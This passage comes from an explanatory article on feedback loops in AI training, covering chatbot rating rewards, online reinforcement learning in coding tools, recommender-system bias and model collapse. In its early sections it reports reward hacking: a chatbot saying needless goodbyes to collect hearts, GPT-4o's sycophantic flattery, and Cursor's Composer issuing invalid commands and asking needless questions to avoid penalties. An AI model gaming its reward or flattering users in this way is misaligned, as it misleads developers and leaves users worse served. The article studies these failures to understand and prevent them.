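| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

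The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with an error range from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have received one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

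Other effects are less obvious than a needless goodbye. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down proper refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

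Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy and good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

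The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI described ratings as an established source of guidance in training and said that this update gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

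OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so it's unknown how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect.

Several tests preceded the release:

- Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
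- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because OpenAI bases such tests on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward also came from ratings. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, training increases the flattery, which then counts as an improvement in the test. To catch the error, the company needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

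OpenAI has since said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over a behaviour problem even when A/B tests look good.

### Coding tools that learn within hours

A programmer usually finds out that code is bad when it fails to run, so reactions to a coding tool should be more reliable than hearts. Cursor trains on these reactions continuously. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the model behind Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests the next edit as someone types. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

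The reward also has to teach the model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore stays silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for later edits elsewhere in the code.

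Updating the weights from these rewards requires users' reactions to the current model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number accepted probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. It updates the model every five hours and tests each new version before release. In A/B tests, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster.

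Composer learned at least two ways to exploit its reward. Training originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command to another program, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue an invalid command and avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

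Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live use than in simulations, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it. This is convincing for broken commands and needless questions, which get in users' way, but weaker for faults that users like or can't see, such as a security hole in code that runs. Jackson and colleagues add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but the two exploits show that it may not.

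Frequent updates keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour and let a company repair a mistake within hours, but they also leave less time to notice a mistake before the next release. OpenAI watched its new model for two days before the problem was clear. A company that updates every five hours could release about nine more versions in that time.

GitHub reports more accepted suggestions in several programming languages after training on the activity of Microsoft employees, but gives no figures. As Meta does with hearts, GitHub cites as evidence of improvement an increase in the same behaviour it collects for training.

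### When users thank the model for failing

Follow-up messages are more plentiful than ratings, but using them in training still requires determining whether each message means that the answer was good. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, label users' reactions in recorded conversations. On two datasets that had their own indications of success, the model's labels matched those indications 81% and 85% of the time. In one of these datasets, it labeled about half of the reactions too unclear to score. Kongsilp also had the model write reactions of specified kinds and then classify them. It misread about half of its own polite complaints as approval, and about half of its sarcastic remarks.

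Kongsilp then tested what such errors do over time. A very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Its score was its average result, out of 100, on 50 separate tasks.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 63 within two weeks, and in a single longer run it was still 61 after a year. When the model judged its own attempts and could see the user's words, the score peaked at 52 in the first week, fell to its starting level by day 14 and was 5 at the end of the year.

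Next, Kongsilp had a separate model with fixed weights judge the reactions. One version of this judge counted warm thanks for trying as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, when each had learned from between one and three failed attempts. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14. By day 60, those four had fallen to 9–22, although few of their lessons were wrong. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty when the judge was given the outcome. Kongsilp couldn't establish whether this shortage caused the decline.

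Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of tasks and the best-trained model in 99%, but the trained model's purchases did not match the requests any better. A model with so little to learn may also be unusually easy to damage. The users in this experiment were simulated, and larger models may respond differently.

Reading feedback accurately can't help if the user doesn't know the outcome. In a second simulation, the model changed bookings and orders for customers who couldn't see the company's database. Customers often sincerely thanked it for tasks it hadn't completed, and 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. After 30 days, a slightly larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true successes also lowered its score, to 13%, so training on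 failures doesn't explain all of the loss. Most of the true successes were airline tasks, and performance on the other kinds fell.

The same rate of misleading thanks does more damage to a weak model than to a strong one. Let p be the share of tasks that the model completes, t the share of completed tasks that end in apparent approval and f the same share for failed tasks. The proportion of approved attempts that really succeeded is

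pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

In retail conversations before any training, Kongsilp measured t at 50% and f at 6%. At those rates, about 65% of the training examples would be true successes for a model that completes 18% of its tasks, but only about 30% for a model that completes 5%. Commercial models fail much less often on easy requests, but on the hardest ones they could fail about as often as the weaker model.

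Kongsilp's results and the companies' gains are compatible because they were measured differently. Meta counted hearts, and Cursor tracked what users did with the code and what they wrote next, whereas Kongsilp checked whether the task had succeeded. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the code comes closest to a test of success. Kongsilp recommends learning from such actions, including returned goods and cancelled bookings, because politeness doesn't stop people from returning a wrong purchase. But actions can also be biased, since people tend to click whatever comes first, and some consequences take weeks to appear.

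### How a few people could influence everyone

Ratings also give users a way to influence the model on purpose. Someone could keep asking the same question until the model gives the answer they want, then rate that answer highly and the others poorly. If the developer trains on those ratings, the preferred answer becomes more likely for everyone.

A small group could have a large effect because so few people rate anything. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a subject that comes up in 5,000 replies would attract about five hearts. Ten people who gave a heart to the same false claim would outnumber the ordinary raters two to one. On a popular subject, they would make little difference. This assumes that the developer gives every rating equal weight and that no other reward penalises the false claim.

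Han and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is occasionally adversarial, and they left such feedback in their training data. Their safety reward might counteract ratings that favour dangerous answers, but there is no obvious reason it would penalise a false statement about a router. Corrêa and colleagues warn that malicious bias in selection could accumulate over generations, though they didn't test this.

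A developer could limit how much each account's ratings count, or check frequently approved claims against other evidence. Some privacy measures complicate the first approach. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, so it would have to look for repeated ratings from one person first. Trained staff at Google review feedback and might catch a crude campaign, but a reviewer who sees a single plausible rating has little reason to suspect that it is part of one.

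## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Search engines, music services and video sites had to learn from ambiguous reactions long before chatbots did. A recommender system picks a few items from a catalogue, people click on some of them, and the clicks train the version that makes the next picks. People can only click on items the system shows them, which creates exposure bias. If the router company's help page lists ten articles out of 500, its click log contains no data on the other 490, and a useful article that starts outside the ten may never get the clicks it needs to be listed. Clicks are also subject to position bias, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom.

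### Correcting clicks for position

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) separates a click into two events. The user first looks at an item, with a probability that depends only on its position, and then decides whether to click.

Suppose article A gets 40 clicks per 100 showings near the top of the help page, and article B gets 15 lower down. If 80% of visitors look at A's position and 20% look at B's, then 50% of those who saw A clicked on it (40/80), compared with 75% for B (15/20). B ranks higher after this correction, but a system trained on the raw counts would leave A on top, where it would keep getting more clicks than B.

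The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, does the same thing click by click. The probability p is called the propensity, and each click counts as 1/p clicks, so a click on A counts as 1.25 and a click on B as 5. If a share r of the people who look at an item click on it, then n showings produce npr clicks on average. Dividing by p leaves nr, which no longer depends on the position. To train a ranking system S, Joachims and colleagues minimise

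(1/n) Σ rank(y | S) / p,

where the sum covers every clicked result y, rank(y | S) is the place that S would give it, and p is the propensity of the place where the user found it.

In simulations, a system trained on weighted clicks came close to one trained on complete human judgements of relevance as the number of clicks grew. A system trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, because more data reduces random error but not bias. The weighted version also beat the hand-tuned ranking of a live search engine for scientific articles.

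The method depends on knowing p, the propensity, which is the probability that a user looks at a result in a given position. To estimate it, Joachims and colleagues swapped that search engine's first result with one from a random position in the top 21 for a week. Comparing the same result's click rates in the two positions shows how much less often people look at the lower one. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 relative to the top position.

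Without such an experiment, the propensities are hard to estimate. A good search engine puts its best results first, so a high click rate at the top reflects both attention and quality. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) tries to separate the two statistically. Logs contain other distortions, such as invalid clicks and deliberate attacks. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that these can spoil propensities learned from the logs, and instead uses fixed weights that rise from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. But those weights come from the click rates at each position, adjusted by a tuning constant, so they also mix attention with quality.

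In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, underestimating small propensities could make the ranking worse, while overestimating them did little harm. A click with an estimated propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 clicks, so a few accidental clicks can dominate the result. Developers often set a minimum propensity, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

Weighting can't help when p is zero, because the 490 unlisted articles have no clicks to weight. The company can learn about them only by showing them to someone. The correction also assumes that position affects only where people look. If visitors click on the first article because they trust the company's ranking, the estimate of 0.50 for A is too high.

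ByteDance avoids the need for propensities by keeping only clicks where the user skipped a suggestion higher in the list. But Joachims and colleagues warn that such data can only contradict the order shown, so a system trained on it tends to reverse the list unless its developers take further precautions.

### What repeated training does in simulations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated many rounds of training on uncorrected choices. The 100 artificial users had fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived, and every user chose one item they hadn't chosen before, based on their own estimate of its value and its place in the list. The study compared four ordinary recommenders, which relied on popularity, item content, friends' choices or patterns in everyone's choices, with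 a random list and an ideal list that followed each user's true tastes.

The researchers measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They subtracted the overlap that the ideal list produced, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway.

When a recommender trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. The overlap rose above the ideal and kept growing when any of the four ordinary recommenders retrained every round, without a matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value generally made choices more like their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, weighting reduced the homogenisation and increased the value.

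Because tastes never change in this simulation, only behaviour narrows, and better recommendations could widen it again. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if being shown an item also changes how much a person likes it. In their simplest model, interest μ in an item changes each time the system shows it:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

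Interest stays the same at the balance point, −b/k. If k is 0.1, any distance from that point roughly doubles every seven showings, so a mild liking or dislike becomes a strong one. If k is −0.1, the distance roughly halves instead. Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

Degeneracy also provably occurs in a much broader class of models, in which interest moves by random steps. The weaker form occurs if interest can always rise when it is above some level and can always fall when it is below that level. Even an interest that wanders at random, without any reinforcement, meets this condition, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The stronger form, in which interest never returns, occurs if the steps have a limited size and extreme interests tend to become more extreme. A recommender can then only slow the process, unless it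 limits how many times it shows each item.

In a simulation of such a user, the system showed five of 100 items at a time. Four of the five recommenders tested soon kept showing mainly the same five items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, though much more slowly. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly made those interests drift faster, because the recommender came across items that reinforced them more strongly. Adding more noise slowed the drift.

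The best remedies were to keep exploring and to add new items at a steady rate. Recommenders that did both stopped the drift, while those that always picked the highest-scoring items did not. This depends on whether repeated exposure strengthens real interests, as with a positive k, or weakens them, as with a song someone has heard too often. Jiang and colleagues point out that interests can't be observed directly, so a company would need a proxy to tell which happens.

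### Field evidence on filter bubbles

A recommender creates a filter bubble if it mostly shows people what they already like or agree with. If the material also becomes more extreme over time, critics call this a rabbit hole. Testing either idea requires an estimate of what people would have watched or read without the recommendations, and clicks on recommendations are a poor guide to that. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) cites estimates that such clicks generate 10–30% of a site's activity, but someone who buys winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

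*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used groups of four automated accounts. All watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos from that history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One of these always took the first video in the sidebar, and the other two picked at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The researchers used 125 histories and deliberately included many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare.

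On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material, and it didn't change noticeably as the accounts watched more. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

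Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. However, the real histories came from YouTube, where earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The experiment shows that someone who started following the recommendations would probably see more moderate videos than if they carried on as before, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. It also compressed months of viewing into days and covered only desktop use after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline content.

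*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another audit with a less reassuring conclusion. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because recommendations can be partisan and still be less partisan than what the same user would choose on their own.

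Studies that use automated accounts can't measure whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. For some, three of every four suggestions agreed with the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had little effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the results don't rule out a gradual effect or one limited to a few susceptible people.

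Experiments on real social networks have run for longer. In a study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. This could mean that the algorithm doesn't affect these attitudes, or that its effect persists after people stop using it.

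An experiment on X in 2023 could separate these possibilities because users could choose either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and some already had the chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched feeds and users who started with the same feed and kept it.

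| Outcome | Switched to the algorithm | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, although that group was about three times as large as the other. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility towards the other party.

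Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and would have kept seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a much smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also be unusual in ways the survey didn't measure, which could explain some of the difference between the two columns.

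These results suggest that recommendations can have lasting effects when they change something the system stores, such as a list of followed accounts. They don't support the view that recommenders generally radicalise people, and they may not apply to platforms with other owners or algorithms. Chaney and colleagues predicted that repeated training makes users' choices more alike (homogenisation). These experiments provide little evidence about this because they changed what a small group saw, mostly measured its political views and left the platform's training unchanged. To test the prediction, a company would have to maintain separate versions of its recommender and train each one only on its own users' choices.

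### Users who train their own recommendations

All these methods treat a click as a reaction to the item, but users may also click to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player that always chose songs at random. They told some participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned mainly from listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it learned. Separately, they told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The analysis covered 657 people.

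Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time did. Promising participants recommendations led them to give about 3.6 more ratings, make about 3.0 more quick skips and spend less time on each song. They seemed to give up some enjoyment to provide more information.

Participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted may explain some of these results, but not all. Those told about listening time gave fewer ratings than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also increased activity among people who had no information about how the system learned.

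In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents said they did such things on real platforms. One gave a thumbs up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. The percentage is very rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and its results varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

If people behave this way, correcting for position isn't enough, because the chance that someone clicks on an item after looking at it depends on how they think the system works. This behavior can also mislead a company testing a new recommender. Cen and colleagues point out that likes might increase because users dislike the new suggestions and are trying to correct them.

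These studies didn't test chatbots, where users' incentives differ. Someone who clicks "like" on a song may get better recommendations the same day, but developers usually use chatbot ratings to train a model that everyone shares, so most people gain little by rating strategically. Persistent memory is more like a personal music feed, so a user who knows that the assistant saves preferences might avoid mentioning a passing interest or exaggerate a lasting one. People can also tell a chatbot directly what they want, so they probably have less need for indirect signals. An experiment could measure how much users change what they write by telling only some of them that their chats will affect later answers.

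### What carries over to chatbots

Exposure bias applies to chatbots at least as strongly as to recommender systems. When a customer abandons a chat, the log records their reaction to the answer they received but nothing about other answers the model could have given. If the next version learns to repeat answers that customers accepted, a better answer that the model rarely gives may never be tried often enough to be judged fairly. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record which recommender was in use along with what people did. For a chatbot, an equivalent record would include the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the memories in the context window.

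Inverse propensity weighting is much harder to transfer to chatbots. A recommender chooses from a fixed catalogue, and its log can record what it showed and where. A chatbot composes its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the number of possible answers is enormous. The developer can calculate the probability of the answer the model gave. But if the answer has 200 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8, its probability was 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰, which is too small for inverse weighting to be useful in practice.

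A developer can estimate how well a new model would do from an old model's logs by weighting each logged answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. This ratio is less extreme than the probabilities themselves but still unstable. If the new model makes every token 1% more likely, a 200-token answer counts about 7.3 times (1.01²⁰⁰). Two answers that give the same advice in different words also count as different items, and for chats collected from another company's model, the developer usually doesn't have that model's probabilities.

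The correction is still practical when a chatbot chooses from a short list, such as a few suggested questions, ten retrieved documents or two complete answers written in advance. If the company randomises some of these choices and records the probabilities, it can use them to weight users' reactions, much as a search engine would.

Recommenders and chatbots also differ in their supply of new material. Jiang and colleagues' remedy of adding new items works for a music service because musicians keep releasing songs, whatever the service recommends. A chatbot can write a new answer every time, but all its answers come from the same weights. In Druck and Smith's simulation, models that were free to name any streamer or restaurant settled on the same few after reading their own articles. When a developer trains the next model on such answers, the loop affects both the catalogue and the selection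 from it.

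## Models trained on text that earlier models wrote

A chatbot's answer can reach a later model through the public web, without passing through any company's logs. A user posts the answer on a public page, a crawler copies the page months later, and a developer adds it to the next model's training data. This is the slowest channel, because developers train large models from scratch much less often than they adjust existing ones. Another company may also train its model on the answer. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this case, in which models influence one another through shared data without anyone intending it.

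Most research on this channel concerns model collapse, the loss of accuracy and diversity in models that learn from earlier models' output.

### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) attributes collapse to three kinds of error. A model learns from a finite sample of text, so it misses some things by chance. It may be too limited to represent the text accurately, like a curve with one peak fitted to data with two. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit the model could achieve.

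A model's limited capacity alone introduces error only once, because a model that can only fit one-peaked curves can exactly copy a one-peaked predecessor, but training on finite samples introduces new error in every generation.

### A normal distribution that learns from itself

Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from the new one, and repeat. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the numbers are most probable. It sets the variance, a measure of spread, to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. They lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the estimate is too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations the expected variance is

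E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ₀².

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A few runs with large variances raise this average, and the median is only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each estimate right on average, so the expected variance stays at σ₀² forever. Individual runs still collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the probability of a standard deviation above any level ε after k generations is at most

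(σ₀/ε) · exp(−k / (4n − 1)),

which falls towards zero as k grows. Larger samples delay the collapse roughly in proportion to n.

The centre of the curve also moves, because each generation's mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. After 100 generations of maximum likelihood with n = 100, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. It is equally likely to move in either direction, so separate runs end in different places.

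### Why rare cases go first

A word that drops out of one generation's text can't come back, because the next model isn't trained on it. If each generation's text is as long as the original, a word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation's text. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is below 0.01%. The table applies a formula from Suresh and colleagues to 100 generations.

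| Occurrences in the original text | Minimum chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The same reasoning applies to a router fault that only a handful of people have ever described online.

Later models would lose much of what was rare long before total collapse, when only a single outcome remains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. With as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset.

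### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it read each block of 64 tokens and write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process up to generation nine.

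Perplexity is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. But those models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

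When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repeated phrases made later models worse, so repetition was not the underlying cause of the decline.

The models wrote their text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing one at random. Beam search leaves out unusual wordings even when the model has learned them, so it probably accounts for some of the lost variety. The main version of the experiment is also a harsh test because it removes all human text after the first generation.

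### What changes if the old data stays

On the web, new pages accumulate alongside old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it, by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose steadily when the new collection replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier ones.

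They then proved a similar result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation produces T examples with noise of variance σ². Write c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) for the first model's error beyond the unavoidable noise. After n generations the error is

cn if new data replaces old, and c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulates.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, which shrinks the effect of its noise on the squared error to 1/i². The table gives the error as a multiple of c. Its middle column covers a variant that discards the old data but makes each synthetic set larger than the last.

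| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by ever larger sets | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Adding more synthetic data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the earlier data stops it. The proof assumes that the original examples stay in the pool and that every generation adds the same number of examples, enough to determine the fit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, some related guarantees also require that the amount of AI-generated data grow no faster than linearly.

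Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose, though slowly. The faces kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories.

### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse. Others require error to grow without limit, variety to vanish, or rare cases to disappear. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it described this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

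A theorem from November 2026 can be read both ways too. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a normal distribution fitted to a growing pool of real and generated numbers, with no labels to tell them apart. At round t, the new batch makes up a fraction bₜ of the pool, and a share rₜ of that batch is real. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

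r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + r₃b₃ + … = ∞.

If nobody adds real data after the start, every term is zero and the fit never converges to the truth. Turgeman and Tirer count this failure to converge as collapse, but they also prove that the expected squared error of the mean stays within twice its starting value, so it isn't collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition.

Any fixed share of real data, however small, satisfies the condition. With batches of equal size, even a share that shrinks like 1/log t is enough, though one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. But convergence can be very slow when the share is small. If more than half of each batch is real, doubling the pool halves the mean's squared error, as it would with real data alone. At a real share of 10%, halving the error takes a pool about 32 times as large.

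Other researchers are less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human text are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists experiments in which synthetic data did serious harm, little harm or some good.

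Some of these findings are compatible because they compare models against different baselines. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing worse than the model would have with the same amount of human text, so a model can improve every year and still count as collapsed. The findings also rest on different assumptions. Turgeman and Tirer's generated numbers come from a model whose form matches the process that produced the real data, whereas a language model has systematic errors that more of its own text can't average out.

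Turgeman and Tirer note that deployed models continue to improve dramatically, which is evidence against a general collapse. It is weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because a model can get better at mathematics while forgetting an obscure dialect. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some losses of this kind but no catastrophic decline, partly because developers filter their data and already hold large collections of older human text. Detecting a loss would require testing successive models on the same rare facts, and even then the cause could be filtering or fine-tuning instead of synthetic text.

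### When bias grows and when it stays stable

Training on model output reduces variety and can also amplify an existing bias. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the second effect with photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the existing labels say "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label calls every new photograph a nurse, so if the dataset doubles, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that samples, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, mislabels more individual photographs but leaves the share at 67%.

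In general, let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in its training data. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the expected bias never departs from its original level by more than

δ · (m + k)/m.

When the model supplies 80% of new labels, the multiplier is 5, so a gap of 2 percentage points can grow to at most 10. For a gap of 20 points the limit is 100, which is too high to be useful.

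Both cases occurred in the experiments. An image classifier trained on a set with too many dogs had a small gap. After about 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 points and its overall accuracy had improved. A second model labelled the people in pictures of activities such as cooking. Women made up 70% of the people in the data for activities where they predominated, but about 90% in the model's initial labels and 97% after 16 rounds. At the same time, the share of men rose in the activities where men predominated.

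Taori and Hashimoto compared beam search with sampling for generating text with GPT-2, a small older model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over the rounds of training, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per output with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The first model already wrote less toxic language than the original text contained, and with beam search the share of toxic outputs fell further, from 14.5% to 11.5%. The loop amplifies any gap between the model's output and the original text, including one that people might welcome.

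Chatbots usually sample, but often with the "temperature" setting lowered, which favours likely words. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement experiments, error grew faster at a low temperature. Deliberately overfitting GPT-2 to its training data also stabilised beam search, but it made the text less coherent and more than doubled the rate at which the model repeated its training data word for word.

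### What people choose to post

The experiments above put every output back into the training data. In practice, people post the answers they find useful, funny or impressive, and this selection shifts the training data toward such answers even if the model has no bias of its own.

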